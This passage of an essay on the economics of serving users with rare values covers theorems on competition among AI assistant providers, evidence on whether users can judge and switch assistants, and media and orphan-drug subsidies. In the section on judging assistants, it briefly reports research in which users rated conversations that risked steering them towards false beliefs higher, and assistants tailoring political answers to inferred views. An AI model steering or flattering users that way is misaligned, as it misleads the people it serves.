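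*u* ≈ the sum of *w* × *U* over all providers, plus a constant

with an error of at most *ε* in every case. In one version of their model, providers first commit to how their assistants will behave, as a company does when it releases a trained model. The user then tries them all and picks the best. The theorem concerns *Nash equilibria*, situations in which no provider could gain by changing its own assistant while the others stayed the same. In every Nash equilibrium, she does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with an assistant that fully shared her aims.

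The ban on negative weights matters a lot for rare values. Suppose sealing the crack is worth 8 points more to her than bait, but every provider would rather she bought bait. Every weighted sum of their benefits then also favours bait, so the error *ε* must be at least 4, and a guarantee that allows a loss of 8 allows her to end up with the bait. Competition therefore protects her only if some provider shares her preference on the question. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all of 21 models leaned towards secular values, which is discouraging, although a model's answers may not reflect what its owner wants.

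The condition could also hold by luck. If every developer aims at the user's values and misses at random, the average of enough attempts will be close to those values. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many developers are enough. With ten possible actions and ten possible sets of facts, 415 independent providers would bring the error below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough if the average is weighted well. But developers who train on similar text probably make similar mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those.

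In one test, a language model judged 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 differently worded instructions, which stood in for 100 imperfect providers. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of judgments had about 52% less squared error than the best single set. However, the target was the judgment of "an everyday person with common sense" in this test and the average human rating in a similar test with films, both of which are very far from a rare taste.

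### A separate assistant for each user

Collina and colleagues' paper on personalisation extended this work to many users. Each provider now cares about what every user does, as a drug company cares about what every doctor prescribes. In the *personalised game*, a provider can commit to a different rule for how it behaves with each user. In the *anonymous game*, it must use one rule for everyone.

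Their main condition, *weak market alignment*, has two parts. The first is that a provider's benefit is roughly a sum of separate benefits from separate users:

provider's benefit ≈ the sum of *λ* × *F* over all users, plus a constant

Here *F* is how much the provider likes what one user does, and *λ* is the weight it puts on that user. This rules out, for example, a provider that wants Anna to buy a product only if Ben doesn't. The other part is the single-user condition, applied to each user in turn:

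user's benefit ≈ the sum of *w* × *F* over all providers, plus a constant

The first formula may be wrong by up to εₚ and the second by up to εᵤ. Only some of the providers need to meet these conditions, so the result still holds if a new provider that doesn't meet them enters the market.

*Strong market alignment* replaces *F* in the first formula with the user's own benefit. A provider that meets this condition wants its users to do well, though it may care about some far more than others. The condition also requires that each user have at least one provider that gives her a positive weight.

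Under weak market alignment, the theorem for the personalised game says that in every equilibrium each user gets at least

benchmark − 2εᵤ − 2εₚ × *μ*

where *μ* is the sum of *w*/*λ* over the providers. The benchmark is what she would get from a fully aligned assistant that knew only what all these providers know. The proof supposes that a user gets less than this and derives a contradiction:

1. Any of these providers could offer her the ideal rule. She would accept, and nothing would change for anybody else.
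2. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing so. For each provider, *λ* × *F* would therefore rise by at most 2εₚ.
3. Dividing by *λ*, multiplying by *w* and adding up the providers shows that the weighted sum of their *F*s would rise by at most 2εₚ × *μ*.
4. That weighted sum matches her own benefit to within εᵤ, both before and after the change. So the ideal rule would improve her benefit by at most 2εᵤ + 2εₚ × *μ*, and she can't have been further below the benchmark than that.

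Providers in this model care about what users do, regardless of whose assistant advises them, and earn nothing from being chosen. Adding a subscription fee wouldn't weaken the argument. A provider that offers a user a better assistant keeps her fee if she is already its customer and gains it if she isn't.

### When everyone gets the same assistant

The result can fail completely if providers can't tell users apart. Collina and colleagues prove this with an abstract example that works roughly as follows. Anna and Ben are each considering opening a shop on one of 100 streets. Choosing the best street is worth 100 points, choosing any other is worth nothing, and not opening is worth 2. A random guess is worth only 1 point on average, so without advice neither opens.

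Two providers know the right street. Provider 1 has a stake in Anna's business and competes with Ben's. It gains 1 point if Anna finds the street and 2 if Ben doesn't open. Provider 2 is in the same position with Anna and Ben swapped.

| What the providers do | Anna | Ben | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One tells everybody | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
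| Provider 1 tells only Anna | 100 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Each tells only its partner | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

In the anonymous game, a provider that speaks up drops from 2 points to 1, so both keep quiet. In the personalised game, provider 1 can go from 2 points to 3 by telling only Anna. Provider 2 then does better by telling Ben, so both users find the street and the providers end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which competition reduces the profits of firms that can charge each customer a different price.

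Developers of open-weight models could face a similar conflict. They might leave out something that a small group needs because most people would use it in a way the developers dislike.

Strong market alignment removes the conflict in this example, because no provider would gain from a user's ignorance. But one rule may still not be ideal for everybody. Collina and colleagues point out that a provider could use the first exchange to ask users what type they are, then give each type its ideal rule. Users have no reason to lie, since nobody else's rule suits them better. But everyone gives up one exchange. If *Δ* is the most that this can cost anyone, the guarantee for a particular user falls by up to

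*Δ* × (the provider's weight on everyone else ÷ its weight on her)

plus a term for errors in the alignment condition. With five equally weighted users, the loss is up to 4*Δ*. If we treat a group as one user and it has a ten-thousandth of the total weight, the loss is up to 9,999*Δ*, so the guarantee is worthless unless an exchange costs almost nothing. Real assistants avoid most of this problem by not asking. People who are happy with the default just start talking, and the person who spares ants adds a sentence.

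In the anonymous game, a newcomer can also leave existing users worse off, much as Waldfogel's apple eaters lost their seller when banana eaters arrived. In one example, a user who was getting 1 point gets only two thirds of a point after another user joins, because the provider now hides from both of them what it doesn't want the newcomer to know. In the personalised game, the original users keep their guarantee whatever the newcomer wants.

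### Adding a fixed cost

Rarity affects these guarantees through *λ*, the weight a provider puts on a user. Suppose we treat a group as one user and a provider weights groups by size, so that *λ* is 0.5 for half the population and 0.0001 for one person in 10,000. If *w* is 1 and εₚ is 0.00001, the term 2εₚ × *μ* is 0.00004 for the large group and 0.2 for the small one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If εₚ is zero, the term is zero for both groups. A provider would then tailor its assistant to a single user with rare values, however small the gain, because adding another rule carries no penalty in the model.

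Collina and colleagues don't consider fixed costs, so what follows is an extension of their theorem and not their own result. Suppose each tailored rule costs a provider *κ*, in the same units as its benefit. In step 2 of the proof, a provider now refuses to offer the ideal rule unless its gain exceeds *κ*. So *λ* × *F* could rise by up to 2εₚ + *κ* before the offer became worthwhile. The other steps don't change, and the user's guarantee becomes

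benchmark − 2εᵤ − (2εₚ + *κ*) × *μ*

Suppose *m* users have the same values, every provider treats them alike, and one rule can serve them all. The provider gains *m* times as much for the same cost, so the last term shrinks to (2εₚ + *κ*) × *μ*/*m*. With ten times as many like-minded users, this part of the possible loss is a tenth as large. This is the preference externality again, and the condition for tailoring a rule is much like the entry condition.

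For example, suppose that a provider's interests match the group's (*w* = 1), that there are no errors, and that moving one of these users from the worst possible service to the best is worth $100 a year to the provider. The table shows how far below the benchmark each user could fall, as a fraction of the distance from the worst service to the best. It uses the yearly costs from the earlier examples, $130,000 for an assistant built with instructions and $710,000 for one built with post-training, and $1 for a user who writes her own instructions.

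| Users who share the rule | Rule costs $1 | Rule costs $130,000 | Rule costs $710,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 | 0.013 | 0.071 |

For an assistant with a billion users, a value held by one person in 10,000 belongs in the bottom row. But if serving each person in that group well were worth only $3 a year to the provider, about what ChatGPT's advertising earns per user, the losses in that row would be 33 times as large. The group would then have a weak guarantee at the middle cost and none at the highest.

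These figures are limits on how badly competition can fail a user, and she may do much better. A provider might serve her out of goodwill, or because a change it made for others suits her too. The biggest difference in the table is between the first column and the rest. If an assistant follows a user's instructions faithfully, it hardly matters how many people share her values.

### Do existing models meet the conditions?

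Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' polling data. Demographic groups represented users, and language models represented providers. The researchers measured a group's benefit from an answer as the share of its members who chose it, and a model's benefit as the probability it assigned to that answer. The questions came from a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy.

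Weighted combinations of models matched the groups' opinions better than the best single model did. Adding models improved the match further, but each one helped less than the one before. Some groups remained harder to match, with errors 5% to 20% above the average for comparable groups. Among ideological groups, very conservative people were consistently the hardest to match. The match for Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on a few models, so these groups would lose more if one of those models disappeared.

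Strong market alignment was harder to satisfy. Its errors were 30% to 40% larger, and giving any group a low weight multiplies them. For ideological groups, the best single model multiplied the error for its worst-served group by about 7, and the worst model by more than 10,000. Adding one or two models greatly reduced the typical multiplier. For religious groups, the multiplier levelled off only with four or five models, more than the number of companies with a large share of the assistant market.

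The test provides little evidence about how real companies would treat small groups. Collina and colleagues assumed that each provider gave every group the same weight, which removes the disadvantage of being a small group. A religion with 2% of the population counted as much as one with 40%. The models were also not competing, and their poll answers may be unrelated to what their owners want users to do. The theorems depend on the largest error in any case, but the test measured a kind of average error, which can be low even if an assistant fails a group on the question its members care about most.

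In the earlier paper, Collina and colleagues used individual respondents instead of groups, which is closer to the question of rare values. Combinations of nine models again did better than any single model. But the results are averages over 50 randomly chosen people per survey, and a random sample of 50 would usually include nobody with a view held by one person in 10,000.

### When platforms choose from the same few models

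Many companies that sell AI services rent a model instead of training one. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study a market in which platforms choose from a shared pool of models, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. A platform earns more the more users it has and the better its model suits them.

A large enough majority can lead every platform to choose the same model. Suppose one model is at least 0.01 points better than every other model for the majority, while for the remaining users the other models differ from it by at most 0.1 points. If the majority makes up at least 95% of users, every platform choosing the majority's favourite is an equilibrium. This holds even if another model is 0.1 points better for the remaining users.

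More choice of models can also make users worse off on average. In an example from Wei and colleagues, two platforms serve two groups of equal size:

| Model | Score with group A | Score with group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

If only models 1 and 2 exist, each platform picks a different one, and the average user gets 0.85. When model 3 becomes available, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84, because group B loses 0.03 and group A gains only 0.01.

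Neither group in the example is a minority, although Wei and colleagues describe the outcome as a sacrifice of minority users. If group A had 80% of the users, both platforms would start with model 1, and group B would get only 0.35. Model 3 would then raise that to 0.77. A good all-round model can therefore harm a group large enough to have its own product and greatly help a group that never had one.

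Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, are more optimistic about variety. They assume that a user is satisfied with any provider that predicts correctly for her, so a provider gains most from users for whom its rivals predict wrongly. When two providers choose between the same two prediction models, they pick different ones if the models' accuracy differs by no more than a third of the share of users for whom exactly one model is right. In the paper's simulations, a few competing providers were enough to satisfy about as many users as possible.

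Their rule also reproduces Steiner's example from television. Game shows lead sports by 34 points, just over a third of 100, so both channels show game shows. With a 60–40 split, one channel would show sports. Assistants overlap much more than game shows and sports do, since nearly any assistant can help with a spreadsheet. This overlap reduces what a provider can gain by being different.

### Learning from the users who stay

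Providers may also serve a group badly because they get too little data from it. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models providers that keep retraining on data from their own users. Users sometimes choose a provider out of habit or loyalty, and otherwise choose the one that serves them best. A provider that serves a group badly attracts few of its members, so it learns little about how to serve them better.

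When at least half of users' choices come from habit, this cycle can leave a provider with a model that is arbitrarily bad for the overall population, even though a model that suits everybody exists. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialization trap. It can help a minority whose members mostly use the same provider, because that provider will specialise in them. People who spare insects are more likely to be scattered among the large providers, each of which gets some feedback from them but far more from everyone else.

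A trapped provider can escape by asking its rivals' models questions and training on the answers. In a simulation with census data and five providers, a trapped provider was about 60% accurate at predicting whether people had jobs. Training on rivals' answers raised its accuracy to 78%, about one percentage point below a model trained on everyone's data. Most of the gain took only 50 to 100 questions.

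This remedy could undermine the protection that Collina and colleagues describe. If all providers learn from the market leader, they may become more capable but more alike, and a user with rare values needs providers whose biases differ. The simulation also used simple models and invented loyalties. Goldstein and Salib think user data has become less important to assistants, which would make the trap less serious.

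### Can users tell which assistant serves them?

In all these models, users can tell good service from bad, but a user with rare values may have too few relevant conversations to judge. Suppose she cares about insects, and they come up in five of her 1,000 conversations a year. A careful assistant respects her values in 95% of those conversations, and a careless one in 80%. The careless assistant still has a 33% chance of making no mistakes all year, and the careful one has a 23% chance of making at least one, so she often won't be able to tell from her own experience which is better.

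People may not notice an assistant's values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants were not told that the chatbot was arguing from a particular set of values. Most trusted it and often treated it as a neutral helper. Those with strong views were more likely to resist its arguments, which is somewhat reassuring.

Users are better at recognising an assistant's bias when the bias is familiar. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), most people could tell whether a chatbot leaned left or right. But researchers had designed those chatbots to be partisan, and Americans have plenty of practice recognising partisans. Few people would be able to tell an assistant's view of insects from its tone.

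Assistants that treat each user differently are even harder to compare. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the political views it inferred from a user's instructions and memory, even on unrelated topics. So the real market already has something in common with the personalised game. But users can't see how an assistant would have answered somebody else. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics, and found that Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. The paper also warns that a developer can change such behaviour from one version to the next without notice, and a user who had carefully compared assistants would then have to start again.

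The more serious worry is that users may prefer an assistant that leads them away from their own values. In research by Sharma and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked moving them towards false beliefs or actions at odds with their values than to those with an ordinary helpful assistant. If users choose assistants by how much they enjoy the conversation, competition will reward whatever they enjoy. The theorem would then guarantee them something other than what they value on reflection.

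### Do people compare and switch?

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different ones for different tasks. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed technology enthusiasts for *Beyond Benchmarks* and found that 82% used at least two assistants. These enthusiasts came mostly from online forums about AI, so they are a poor guide to other users.

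Using several assistants could help people with rare values. Someone who cares about ants, for example, could ask one assistant about them and use another for spreadsheets. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users but had 33% of coding tasks, so a product can do well in a niche without being most people's main assistant. But values are harder to separate out than coding because they can come up in any task. A user who cares about slugs may ask her usual assistant to plan a vegetable garden and get a plan that includes slug pellets.

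Zou also offered people hypothetical subscriptions and found that they would pay about $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored content in answers. Users evidently care about a provider's outside interests when someone points them out, but they often don't know much about their provider. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations, which is usually easier to look up than how an assistant weighs insects' lives.

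The direct cost of switching providers is small. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the price of continuing a long conversation with one provider to the price of moving it to another. At 200,000 tokens, the first message to the new provider cost about 26 times as much, because the old provider had stored the conversation and charged much less to reuse it. But the new provider charged less than the old one would have without the stored copy, so it charged no penalty for switching. At the GPT-5 price given earlier, processing all 200,000 tokens from scratch would cost 25 cents.

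Losing what an assistant has learned is a bigger obstacle to switching. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store memories in separate systems with no shared format, and that simply copying memories between different models can worsen the models' performance. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew how much he loved birds, and teaching another model would take too much effort. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that this kind of attachment will concentrate the market unless people can take their history with them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents this as a smaller problem, because AI agents could do most of the work of switching. People would then be tied to an assistant only by information they can't export.

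Anything that makes switching assistants harder weakens the theorem's guarantee. If switching is as bad for a user as losing 10 points of benefit, her provider can serve her up to 10 points worse than a rival would without losing her. Switching will often be harder for people with unusual values. Someone whose tastes match the default loses little by starting again with a new assistant, while someone who has spent a year correcting hers has to repeat the corrections. The exception is someone who can describe what matters to her in a few sentences, because she can paste them into any assistant.

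## What subsidies, ownership rules and public broadcasters did for minority audiences

Competition can't help a group if no seller expects to recover the cost of serving it. Governments faced this problem in media decades ago. Some supplied the missing programmes themselves, while others paid private publishers or helped members of minorities buy stations.

A grant *S* that doesn't depend on the number of users changes the entry condition to

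*n* × (*r* − *c*) + *S* ≥ *F*

The magazine about sparing insects needed 2,000 subscribers to cover its fixed cost of $50,000. A $20,000 annual grant cuts the number needed to 1,200. But if 2,500 people would have subscribed anyway, the publisher keeps the grant and readers gain nothing. The result could be worse if the government gave the grant to a second magazine on the same subject. If each attracted 1,250 subscribers, the subsidised magazine would survive and the original would close. Economists call it *crowding out* when a subsidised product displaces a private one that would otherwise have existed.

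### Public radio in large and small cities

American public radio stations get most of their money from donations and business sponsorship, and until 2025 they also received federal funds. In *Public Radio in the United States* (1997; journal version 1999), Berry and Waldfogel asked whether the public money filled gaps left by commercial stations or paid for competition with them. The money went mainly to news, classical music and jazz, each of which some commercial stations also offered.

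Crowding out is hard to observe because it partly consists of stations that never opened. Counting stations can also mislead, because a city with many classical music fans may have both a public and a commercial classical station even if one hurts the other. Berry and Waldfogel therefore checked both whether public classical stations kept commercial ones out of a market and whether the two took listeners and revenue from each other.

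Whether public radio stations displaced commercial ones depended on the format and the size of the city. NBER's *Does Public Radio Compete with Commercial Radio?* (1998), a summary of Berry and Waldfogel's research, describes data from 165 markets, which they divided into five groups by population. Public stations could duplicate commercial ones only in the larger markets. There, public classical stations displaced commercial ones, and public jazz stations did so to a much lesser extent. Public and commercial news stations did not seem to be substitutes.

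The effect of a public station depends on the size of the audience, because a commercial station needs a minimum number of listeners to operate. Suppose a commercial classical station needs 10,000 regular listeners. A city with 4,000 classical fans won't get one, so a public station gives them a service they would otherwise lack. A city with 15,000 fans will get one, but if a public station opens and takes 6,000 of them, the commercial station is left with 9,000 and closes. The fans in the second city still have one classical station, perhaps with fewer advertisements.

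Most public radio subsidies went to stations without direct commercial competition, but Berry and Waldfogel estimated that about a quarter supported stations that competed directly with existing commercial ones. For classical music and jazz, they estimated that a third of the funding went to markets that would have had similar commercial programming anyway. They did not conclude that this money was wasted, because they had not measured how similar the stations were or how much listeners valued the differences.

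Commercial classical radio has since shrunk. The federal National Endowment for the Arts counted 40 commercial classical stations in 1998 and 28 in 2005, and the number of listeners fell by 26%. So a public classical station is now less likely to have a commercial rival to displace. But public stations may have helped cause the decline, and the count can't show whether they did.

The way the government distributed its grants also weakened public radio as a remedy for neglect. According to *This American Radio* (2003), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, public stations facing budget cuts in the early 1980s could either rely on volunteers and listeners' donations or do market research and seek business sponsors, as commercial stations did. Most took the commercial path, partly because the government favoured stations that could attract large audiences and private money. Grants that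 grow with the audience give stations the same reason to follow the majority as advertising does.

### A television channel in Welsh

The 2021 census counted about 538,000 Welsh speakers in Wales. Before 1982, Welsh speakers had a few programmes in their language on the BBC and ITV, the two main British broadcasters. The government abandoned a promise to give them a channel, but reversed that decision in 1980 after Gwynfor Evans, president of the Welsh nationalist party, threatened to starve himself to death. The channel, S4C, began with 22 hours of Welsh a week alongside English programmes, and now broadcasts about 125 hours a week, all in Welsh.

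S4C gets nearly all its money from the licence fee that British households pay to watch television. The first five rows below come from S4C's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), and dividing the first row by the last two of these gives the cost per viewer:

| S4C in 2024–25 | |
|---|---|
| Income from the licence fee | £94.8 million |
| Commercial income | £1.7 million |
| Average cost of an hour of newly commissioned programmes | £47,601 |
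| Weekly television viewers in Wales | 306,000 |
| Weekly television viewers in the whole UK | 454,000 |
| Licence fee income per weekly viewer in Wales | £310 |
| Licence fee income per weekly viewer in the UK | £209 |

Cost per hour watched is a better measure than cost per weekly viewer, because anyone who watches for three minutes in a row counts as a weekly viewer. People watched about 5.4 million hours of S4C's programmes online, which S4C says was 14% of all its viewing. This implies about 38 million hours in total, at a public cost of roughly £2.50 an hour. The true cost is higher because the BBC also supplied 532 hours of programmes, including the news, at its own expense.

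S4C earned about 4p in commercial income for each hour watched. A private channel would try harder to sell advertising and would make cheaper programmes, but it would still have to close a very large gap between its income and its costs. Public money has therefore probably displaced very little private television in Welsh.

It is less clear from the channel's audience figures whether Welsh speakers use it. Only about half of its weekly viewers in Wales speak Welsh, and they make up roughly a quarter of all Welsh speakers. Sport accounts for much of the rest of the audience. The most popular broadcast of the year was a football match between Wales and Iceland, which reached 440,000 people, followed by a rugby match against Australia. Viewers don't need much Welsh to follow either match. The third was *Patrôl Pawennau*, a Welsh version of the children's cartoon *PAW Patrol*, with 207,000. The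 most popular drama reached 166,000.

S4C's £95 million a year doesn't pay for enough new programmes to fill its channel, and repeats made up 69% of the hours it broadcast. The BBC's *S4C to put more emphasis on 'digital first' content* reports that the main channel could show even more repeats and fewer original programmes under a new strategy to make more for people who watch online. Online viewing rose by 22% in 2025–26, according to Advanced Television's *S4C reports record streaming hours* (2026).

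### What happened when federal money stopped

A group can lose a publicly funded product for reasons unrelated to the group. In the summer of 2025, the US Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already allocated to public broadcasting, as Nieman Reports' *With Cuts to Federal Funding, How Will Public Media in the U.S. Survive?* describes. President Trump had accused the national networks, NPR and PBS, of bias against conservatives, which both deny.

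NPR was the main target, but it received less than 2% of its revenue directly from the federal government. Local radio stations received 8% to 10% on average, and rural stations depended most on federal money because they had the fewest donors. In *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, Folkenflik (2026) reported a year later that stations and networks had laid off more than 500 people. By then, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had distributed the federal money since the 1960s, had closed.

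To keep its funding from the state, its remaining public funder, South Dakota Public Broadcasting promised to keep broadcasting the legislature's sessions and all high-school varsity games. That left little to cut except news, so it laid off seven of its 11 journalists and cancelled a programme of interviews with local people. In effect, the state decided that viewers of the legislature and school sports would lose least.

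Donors then replaced much of the money. South Dakotans gave a record $8 million, and the station rehired the host of the cancelled programme to make a podcast. WNIN in Indiana lost about half its budget because the state had cut its funding too, and it laid off a fifth of its staff. Its members gave about 40% more than usual, and it expected to end the year with a surplus.

These donations support critics' claim that people who value public media can pay for it themselves. They also fit the theory, because a station that relies on donors can collect far more from a devoted listener than from a casual one, which the opera with four admirers could not do at a single price. Some first-time donors to South Dakota's station gave thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. But a poor audience can't give much however devoted it is, and anger at the cut may not last. The president of KCRW in Los Angeles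 told Folkenflik that donations there were already falling back towards their earlier level.

*A year after Trump funding cuts, public media finds support from audiences* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that KSUT, a rural Colorado station whose audiences include tribal listeners, lost 20% of its annual funds. Its listeners donated enough that the station made no cuts, and Congress later restored aid to stations like it through the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Tribal listeners had allies among Republican lawmakers, which other small audiences may not have. Folkenflik, who works for NPR, describes a few stations but does not measure what listeners lost across the country, so it is too early to say which groups the funding cuts have harmed.

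Some economists would see less need for public funding. The Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, has pointed out that the case for public broadcasting is harder to make when there are hundreds of cable channels and online videos for every obscure interest. This is a good argument about jazz, since the same recording can serve listeners anywhere, but it applies less well to local programming such as interviews with South Dakotans.

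### Helping members of minorities to buy stations

In 1978 members of racial minorities owned about 40 of the roughly 8,500 broadcasting stations in the United States. That year the FCC began issuing tax certificates that let owners postpone the tax on their profit when they sold a station to a minority-controlled buyer.

Suppose an owner bought a station for $2 million and now has an offer of $10 million. At a tax rate of 28%, the owner would pay $2.24 million on the $8 million profit and keep $7.76 million. If a minority buyer offered only $9 million, the owner would keep all of it for now, because the certificate deferred the tax. The certificate therefore let minority buyers acquire stations for less, but it didn't change the cost of running a station or what advertisers would pay for its audience.

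By 1995 the FCC had issued more than 350 certificates, mostly for radio, and minorities owned more than 300 stations. This would help minority listeners only if the new owners broadcast something different. They might not, since any owner who wants the largest profit should choose the same format. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that ownership explained almost none of the differences in political slant among newspapers.

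In radio, however, minority ownership does seem to have increased programming for minorities. *Testing Minority Preferences in Broadcasting*, which describes itself as the first econometric test of the question, concluded that more minority-owned stations meant more minority-oriented programming. Siegelman and Waldfogel likewise found that policies promoting minority ownership increased such programming. This is a stronger claim than a correlation between ownership and programming, which could arise if minority owners bought stations that already served minorities. Perhaps minority owners knew of audiences that others had overlooked, or accepted a lower profit to serve them.

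In a later study by Waldfogel, members of minorities owned 260 of the 8,236 stations, or about 3%, according to MediaPost. They owned 16.6% of the Spanish-language stations and 11% of the urban ones, so they were much more likely than other owners to serve minority audiences. But other owners ran more than four fifths of the stations in both formats. Most programming for minorities therefore came from owners who presumably provided it just because it was profitable.

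Critics of the tax certificates alleged that some minority buyers were fronts for white investors who kept control. Buyers also had to keep a station for only one year, so some could resell it quickly at a profit. Congress ended the scheme in 1995 after the media company Viacom agreed to sell its cable systems for about $2.3 billion to a group led by Frank Washington. Washington, a black businessman, had helped devise the policy while working for the government. The sale would have let Viacom postpone hundreds of millions of dollars in tax. Cable systems mostly carry channels that other companies make, so the sale would have done little for minority programming even if the deal was entirely honest.

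The link between owners and programming also affected court rulings. In 1990 the Supreme Court upheld two other FCC policies that favoured minority owners, on the grounds that they would make broadcasting more diverse. Two years later an appeals court struck down a similar preference for women because the FCC had not shown that women who owned stations broadcast anything different.

### Keeping a town's second newspaper open

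Norway began subsidizing newspapers in a weak market position in 1969, and Sweden followed in 1971. Both governments worried about what the Swedish media researcher Lars Furhoff called the circulation spiral. Advertisers prefer a town's largest paper, so the second paper earns less per reader, cuts its newsroom and loses more readers. Most papers supported a political party, so a town that lost its second paper usually also lost one party's perspective.

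Sweden's main newspaper grant went to papers that reached less than a set share of local households, at first about half. Suppose a town's second paper has 9,000 subscribers, earns $200 from each after printing and delivery, and spends $2.5 million on its newsroom. It loses $700,000 a year, so an annual grant of $700,000, or about $78 per subscriber, would keep it open.

Second papers had closed in large numbers in both countries during the 1950s and 1960s, and closures slowed once the grants began. The grants probably caused much of the slowdown, but their effect is hard to measure because almost every paper that qualified received one and advertising also grew strongly in the 1980s. *Arbetet*, a Social Democratic daily in Malmö, closed in 2000 despite decades of heavy support.

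A surviving paper did not always give readers an independent alternative. In several Swedish towns, including Gävle and Sundsvall, one company came to own both dailies. The owner had good reason to keep both, since only the weaker one received a grant, but could share staff and articles between them. Readers still had a choice of editorial opinions, though probably less choice of reporting.

Support for a second paper is unlikely to destroy the first, which is by definition stronger, but it can be unfair to other competitors. After the European Commission objected, Sweden agreed in 2010 to reduce its payments to big-city papers. In 2024 it replaced the scheme with one that focuses on local journalism.

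Norway came closest to subsidising uncommon values. Besides towns' second newspapers, it supports national dailies with a distinct outlook, such as the left-wing *Klassekampen*, the Christian *Vårt Land* and *Nationen*, which promotes the interests of farmers and rural areas. Their subscribers number in the low tens of thousands, in a country of more than five million people. A separate grant supports newspapers that serve the Sami, an indigenous people.

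### Drugs for rare diseases

Media researchers usually have to judge a remedy by how many stations or newspapers it produced. With medicines, researchers can check whether people used the product and lived longer. *Does Misery Love Company*, by Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, applied preference externalities to disease. A drug is costly to develop and usually cheap to make, so a patient with a common disease benefits from the many others who have it.

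The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 changed two terms in the entry condition for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It lowered *F* through a tax credit, originally half the cost of clinical trials. It raised *r* by barring other companies for seven years from selling the same drug for the same disease, which mattered most for drugs without patents.

Suppose a drug costs $300 million to develop, including $200 million for trials. It would treat 10,000 patients and earn $3,000 a year per patient after manufacturing costs. That comes to $210 million over seven years, which is less than the development cost, so no company develops it. The tax credit covers half the trial costs, which lowers the development cost to $200 million, enough for a company to go ahead.

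Drug companies brought fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act and more than 200 in the two decades after it. Biology also advanced greatly in those years, so some of these drugs would have appeared without the Act.

Lichtenberg and Waldfogel compared medical conditions with one another before and after the Orphan Drug Act. In both periods, patients were better off if more people shared their condition. This advantage seems to have shrunk after the Act, because drug use and lifespans increased more for conditions in which orphan drugs were widely used. But scientists may also have been closest to being able to treat those conditions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the Act caused all of the improvement.

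Lichtenberg (2011) later estimated how new drugs for rare diseases had affected the years of life lost to death before 65. In France, the years lost fell by 1.8% a year, and would have fallen by only 0.6% a year without the drugs. In the United States, the drugs reduced the annual growth rate of years lost by 4.2 percentage points. These estimates measure the value of the drugs, regardless of why companies developed them.

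The main criticism of the Act is that it also rewarded drugs that would have been profitable without it. A critique on the website of Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, gives the example of Protropin, a growth hormone made by Genentech. Protropin counted as an orphan drug but had American sales of $157 million in 1990, and patients could pay as much as $30,000 a year for such hormones. Eligibility depends on the number of American patients, regardless of the drug's price or foreign sales. Companies can also qualify by dividing a common disease into narrow types that each have fewer than 200,000 patients, which the critique calls "salami slicing".

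Congress originally required a company to show that it could not expect to recover its costs. In 1984, it also let companies qualify if a disease had fewer than 200,000 patients. Counting patients is much easier than predicting profit, but a market with few patients can still be profitable. A researcher quoted by Medical Xpress (2023) pointed out that a company earns as much by charging one person a million dollars as by charging a million people one dollar each.

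*The Orphan Drug Act at 35* argues that the most profitable price for a new orphan drug appears to be higher than it was in 1983, so a drug should need fewer patients to be worth developing. It also compares some of these markets to natural monopolies because they have so few patients. A second company may therefore stay out even after the seven years are over.

The Act is good evidence that lower development costs and protection from rivals can bring products to small groups. But drug companies can charge high prices partly because insurers and governments pay most of the bill, and because patients may die without the drug. Neither is true of newspapers or magazines, so a similar law would give their publishers much less to gain.

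### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Did the group gain something it used? | Did private supply suffer? | Who chose the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public radio | Yes, where no commercial station offered the format | Yes, mainly classical stations in large cities | Stations and the bodies that funded them |
| S4C | Yes, though most Welsh speakers don't watch in a given week | Hardly at all | The British government, under pressure from campaigners |
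| Minority tax certificates | It gained programming, mostly on existing stations | Stations changed hands, and some changed format | The FCC, the courts and Congress |
| Nordic press support | Yes, where a second paper survived | Probably little | Parliaments, through a formula |
| Orphan Drug Act | Yes, and some patients lived longer | Little, but it also paid for drugs that needed no help | Congress, by counting patients |

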